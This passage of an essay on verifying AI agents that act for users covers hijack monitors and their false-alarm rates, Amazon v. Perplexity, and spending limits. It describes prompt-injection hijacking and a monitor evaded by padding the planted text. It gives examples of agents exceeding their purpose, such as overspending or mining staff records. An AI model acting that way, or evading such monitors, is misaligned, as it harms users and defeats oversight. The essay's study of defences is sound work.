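Harm rose in all three harnesses when the labels were attested, though barely in OpenClaw. The proof accurately identified a subagent's model but did not cover the subagent's secret instruction. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to attestation keeping the label in view and making it more credible. Their explanation is plausible, but the test covers only one orchestrator and doesn't isolate the cause.

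Mao and colleagues favor hiding the labels, which improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses. But hiding them didn't reliably reduce the final harm, which rose slightly in two of the harnesses.

When all four subagents had answered and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterward. An airline could make a similar mistake by checking requests from a well-known operator less carefully. It should apply Alice's €200 limit whichever company signed the request.

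### An agent that goes too far

In the third failure, Alice's agent tries to spend €260 on the last seat before the weekend, even though nobody has attacked it. The €200 limit in her token lets the airline refuse.

A hijacked agent might send exactly the same request as an overeager one. The airline couldn't tell which had sent it, but it can refuse the request without knowing. The difference matters afterward, because Alice should stop using a hijacked agent but may only need to give an overeager one a higher limit.

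If Alice's token contains only the permission "change bookings", the airline will accept the €260 change. The harness has her original instruction and could compare the price with it, so the operator is better placed than the airline to catch this error, unless the token includes her limit.

An agent with a genuine credential can make mistakes without exceeding its permissions. For example, a company might give an agent access to staff records to answer questions about vacation days, and the agent might use them to report on who is likely to resign. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* that a security check should compare an agent's actions with its purpose as well as its permissions. Such a check could catch mistakes that verifying the credential would miss.

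### Comparing an agent with its own past

Behavioral evidence is most useful once the airline knows which agent it is dealing with. The airline can then check whether agent-7f3 is acting as it usually does and as Alice's permission would suggest, rather than whether it looks like an honest agent in general. The limit on behavioral tests still applies, but a thief's behavior may differ much more from that of one particular agent than from that of honest agents as a group.

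The Drift theft shows how large that difference can be. The intruder connected from rented servers and from Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, although Drift had its own fixed list of addresses. One of the intruder's programs identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". At Cloudflare, the intruder counted the company's records, exported all its case text at once and then deleted the export job. A chat agent would have little reason to do any of this.

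Monitoring may detect misuse of a genuine credential, but detection isn't guaranteed. Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, reports that activity from the stolen tokens resembled that of legitimate integrations, yet Darktrace's software flagged anomalies at some customers. Foulger works for Darktrace, which sells this software.

A hijacked agent is harder to detect than someone using a stolen credential, because it keeps its usual address, key and typing pattern, and only its choices change. Researchers have therefore built monitors that check an agent's tool calls for signs that it has started following someone else's instructions.

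Copty and colleagues at Microsoft give their monitor a profile of the agent's purpose, tasks, tools and data, drawn from company policies and the agent's configuration. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that agents read. The monitor's AUROC was 0.949 with the profile and 0.843 without any information about the agent. With the profile, it caught 93.3% of successful hijacks, and 75.9% of its alarms were correct.

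These figures imply a false positive rate of about 9%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about 17% of the alarms would be correct. The false positive rate may be different for honest agents, because nearly all the negative examples were failed attacks, and only 97 of the 10,536 runs contained no attack.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several monitors on AgentDojo and a synthetic benchmark, AgentDrift, and calculated how the monitors would perform if 2% of sessions were hijacked. Two of their detectors learned from records of tool calls. Another monitor, the existing AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request.

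| Monitor | Benchmark | Hijacks caught | False positive rate | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and behavior | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

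The detector in the first row has an AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, warns that people will stop trusting a detector within a day if it interrupts them too often.

The learned detectors also depended on familiar conditions. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, the false positive rate of the detector in the first row rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either benchmark, could still rank hijacked runs above honest ones.

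An attacker could probably evade the learned detectors. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attacker's planted text, the first detector's catch rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence detector then caught nothing. They didn't test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. They also reviewed eleven published evaluations of such detectors, only one of which tested detectors against attackers who adapt.

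### What nobody has measured

Most of these monitors compare an agent's actions with its task or with examples of attacks. Two others come closer to comparing an agent with its own past behavior. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns patterns from an agent's earlier runs and checks new runs against them. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports an F1 above 0.94 but notes that its method needs labeled examples for each kind of task. Abbasi and colleagues count about half of the test runs as attacks, so the F1 is a poor guide to how often the alarms would be right in practice.

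*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also records where each value in a request came from. For example, it could detect that Alice's agent had taken a new card number from a web page, when earlier card numbers had always come from Alice. If its rules are inconclusive, a language model compares the action with the user's stated intent. This seems more promising than looking for unusual timing, because it examines how the attacker's text influenced the agent.

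But the harness has to collect that record, because the airline can't see what the agent reads. Operators are limited too, because current agent frameworks lack the infrastructure to keep a record of normal behavior across sessions, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*.

No published study seems to report detection and false positive rates for an outside service that knows which agent is calling and has that agent's real history. Shavit's simulated takeovers are the closest test, and even the best behavioral detector in them missed most of the intruder's actions. A better test would follow real agents for months, through software updates and changes in their users' habits, and include thieves who try to imitate the agents.

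It would also need honest sessions that look suspicious. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists as an open question how a monitor can tell whether an agent has sensibly changed its plan or an attacker has changed it. If a storm closes an airport, Alice's agent may search for dozens of flights in a minute after months of making two or three requests at a time. Thousands of other agents will do the same that morning, and a detector that relies on their histories could block them when their users need them most.

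## What should a service do when an agent shows no credential?

Suppose Alice uses an assistant built into her browser. She has logged in to the airline's website, and the assistant opens the flight-change page and fills it in for her. It carries no token and doesn't sign its requests. The airline receives the same cookies (the small files that keep her logged in) as if she had clicked the buttons herself.

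### Why a missing credential is weak evidence

In the briefing *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises public services and businesses to prepare both for agents that declare themselves and for agents that are practically indistinguishable from customers.

An honest agent can lack a credential for ordinary reasons. Its operator may not have adopted any of the new standards, or the airline may not accept them. The assistant in Alice's browser already has a working session, so its maker has little reason to add a credential. Some users may prefer an agent that attracts no attention. Flanagan's examples are someone who needs help with websites because of a disability, someone managing a medical condition, and a contractor looking for new work without telling current clients.

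The airline learns little from a missing credential if most honest agents lack one too. Suppose 10,000 agents visit, 100 of them impostors, and no impostor has a credential. If 90% of the honest agents have none either, impostors make up 1.1% of the agents without credentials, compared with 1% of all agents. If only 5% of the honest agents lacked credentials, impostors would make up about 17% of that group. A missing credential would then be a reason for caution, but about five in six agents without one would still be honest.

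### Three policies and whom they harm

The airline can refuse agents without credentials, treat them as the logged-in customer, or admit them but limit what anyone can do in a session.

| Policy | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Customers whose honest agents have no credential, small developers, and people whom the airline mistakes for agents |
| Treat as the customer | Customers whose password a thief has stolen or whose agent an attacker has hijacked |
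| Admit with limits | All customers, slightly, through extra confirmations, and victims of thefts too small to trigger one |

The airline can refuse only the agents it recognizes as agents. Fingerprinting can find some of them, but refusal may still block honest agents that don't hide and let in impostors that pass for people.

If the airline treats the agent as Alice, the agent gets all her authority, and the airline can't enforce her €200 limit. Loosemore recommends treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. A valid session also doesn't prove that Alice sent the agent, since a thief with her password can open one too.

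### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon chose to refuse access and sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. The lawsuit led to the first federal appeals decision on AI agents and computer-crime law.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity dated October 31, 2025, from Moez Kaba, a lawyer for Amazon, gives Amazon's account of how the dispute began. According to the letter, Perplexity placed customers' orders in 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, and stopped when Amazon objected. Amazon says that in August 2025 it noticed the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser working in customers' own accounts while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released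 a version that got around the block.

Amazon could detect Comet at first, but for less than a day. Kaba complained in the letter that Amazon couldn't monitor an agent that hid, that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery, and that attackers could hijack it through prompt injection. Kaba didn't allege that Comet shopped without its users' permission.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its website. Amazon claimed that it couldn't distinguish the activity of Perplexity's Comet from a human user's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, a law firm's summary. Perplexity replied that users' credentials stayed on their own devices, according to Insurance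 Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). It also argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy customer data it had collected this way. Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, and the permission Comet had from its users did not replace Amazon's.

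Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask a higher court, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17, so the injunction never took effect.

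### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. He added that much of the case turned on finding the right analogy. In its decision of August 4, the court looked closely at how the system works, and found an explanation in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) especially clear. When someone asks the Assistant to find a product:

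1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send navigation instructions back to the user's computer.
4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the browser, which sends any further requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this record, the user rather than Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim against Perplexity. The California claim failed for the same reason,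 and the court vacated the injunction.

Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges distinguished that case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

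The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in favor of defendants. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the court worried Amazon's reading of the law could expose users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The court also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak.

### What the decision leaves open

The ruling covers only what "access" means in these two laws as applied to the Assistant, based on the evidence presented. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A company whose servers contact a website directly, or that controls its agent more closely, might still be liable. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges assessed only how likely Amazon was to win.

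Amazon can also still set terms of service for its users, as the court observed in a footnote. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now pursue the users themselves. He says that ordinary people may face legal risks for everyday browsing if websites can enforce any restriction they write, but that website owners also need some power to keep out visitors they have clearly rejected.

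The decision does not require Amazon to give Comet access. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, advise retailers to write clearer terms, improve bot detection and limit how quickly an account can make transactions.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

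The dispute then returned to the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges about its servers. If Amazon shows that Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's directly, the August ruling loses its main factual basis.

Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. According to Constantin, Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords.

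Alice's airline has to find out whether the user sent the agent. The litigation settles little about that kind of fraud, because the judges had to decide who accesses a website when a user has sent an agent.

### Limiting the action

Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, proposes a method that doesn't depend on detecting agents. If an agent presents evidence, the service checks who runs it, whether the person's permission covers the exact action, and whether that permission is still valid. With or without evidence, the service also limits consequential actions. It can cap spending, ask the person for fresh confirmation, send a receipt and offer a way to undo the result.

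One of Loosemore's diagrams includes the rule "No signature, no entry." That rule can work for a separate channel the airline opens for agents. But an agent without a signature can still use the ordinary website in Alice's session, so the limits have to apply there too, including when Alice herself is clicking.

The airline might adopt these rules:

- An account can spend up to €200 a day without further approval. A cap on each purchase instead of the daily total would let an impostor buy ten €200 tickets.
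- For anything above €200, a refund to a new card, or a change of name or contact details, the airline asks Alice to confirm in an app on her phone.
- After every change, it sends her a receipt with the price and the new departure time.
- She can undo a change for 24 hours, and the airline holds her old seat until then.

The confirmation has to reach Alice by a route that the agent doesn't control. An assistant in her browser may be able to open her email and click a confirmation link, so a phone prompt that requires her fingerprint is safer. The airline also has to send receipts to the address it had on file before the visit, or a thief could change the address first.

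Suppose the stranger has stolen Alice's password, and the airline doesn't notice anything unusual about the agent that logs in:

| What the impostor tries | If the airline treats it as Alice | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Move her flight for €195 | She loses €195 and her original seat | She can undo the change when she sees the receipt |
| Send a €600 refund to another card | She loses €600 | The airline waits for her confirmation |
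| Copy her passport number | The stranger has it | The stranger has it |

These limits don't help in the last row's case. The airline can't undo a disclosure, so it would have to hide most of the number even from logged-in customers.

The limits also help if Alice's own agent is hijacked. Hidden text could still make it choose the 5:40 a.m. connection for €195, but the receipt would show her the departure time while she could still reverse the change.

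### How much would the limits save?

Suppose impostors get into 100 accounts undetected and try to buy €1,500 worth of tickets through each account with the customer's saved card. If the airline treats them all as customers, the loss is €150,000.

With the limits, each impostor can spend €200 immediately but needs the customer's confirmation for the other €1,300. If 70 customers see the receipt in time and undo the first purchase, the other 30 lose €6,000 between them. If 10 customers approve the larger purchase without reading the prompt, and don't notice in time to undo it, they lose another €13,000. The total is €19,000, about 13% of the loss without limits.

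These numbers are invented, but they show how much the loss depends on customers reading the prompt. If 50 customers approved it carelessly, the loss would rise to €71,000, which is still less than half the original loss. The airline would achieve this reduction without identifying any impostors.

This protection can cost sales, because the airline can't sell a seat while holding it for Alice. Customers could also use the undo period to keep two seats while they decide. A change can't be undone once the flight has left.

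Other services may find it even harder to set limits. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that the approach can work, but doesn't yet know whether it will suit benefits, health care or housing. Limits on individual actions also do little to control the number of requests. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them.

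### When confirmations defeat the purpose

People delegate errands so that they don't have to attend to them. If a customer in a long meeting asks an agent to book a €900 trip, the fare may be gone by the time the customer sees the service's request for confirmation. A service that asks the customer to confirm every step leaves the agent with little to do except fill in forms.

Frequent prompts also make careless approval more likely, because customers learn that the right answer is almost always yes. South and colleagues worry about this "prompt fatigue." If 5% of a million sessions exceed the cap, the airline sends 50,000 prompts, nearly all about purchases that customers want.

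A higher cap would mean fewer prompts but let impostors take more. The airline could instead let an agent skip the prompt if it presents a token showing that Alice has already approved this purchase. Operators would then have a reason to adopt credentials, while agents without them could still use the service.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

According to Constantin, Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that applications that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Hendrickson compared them to food delivery apps, which have to deal with the restaurants whose food they deliver.

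Identification has practical benefits too. If researchers find a way to hijack a popular agent, a service that can recognize that agent can lower its spending cap until the operator fixes the problem. Knowing who runs an agent helps settle who pays for its mistakes. Widespread identification would also make a missing credential more informative, as in the example where only 5% of honest agents lacked one.

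However, an impostor can ignore the requirement, and an honest agent may lose access by obeying it. An agent that followed Amazon's terms would identify itself and then stay out of the customer's account, so it couldn't do the shopping its user wanted. That gives developers a reason to hide their agents. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep competitors out, since it is building its own shopping agents. Flanagan observes that agents threaten some existing business models when they complete purchases without their users seeing an advertisement.

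Mandatory identification can also expose users' private information. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A service that learned all of this would know far more than it needed to sell a ticket.

Small developers and people who run their own agents would have the most trouble complying. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop is also its operator, so they would need their own signing key. That key would make them easy to track, and few services would trust it. Researchers and journalists could face similar problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the Perplexity case, points out that many tools used by researchers and journalists also depend on users who volunteer access to their own accounts. EFF adds that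 large companies often use the CFAA against newcomers who build useful tools.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these harms. The airline could let any agent compare fares anonymously, as long as it didn't overload the website, and ask for evidence of permission only when the agent tried to spend money or change a booking. The agent could prove its permission with a token or a privacy-preserving credential. If it had neither, the airline could ask Alice whether she had authorized it.
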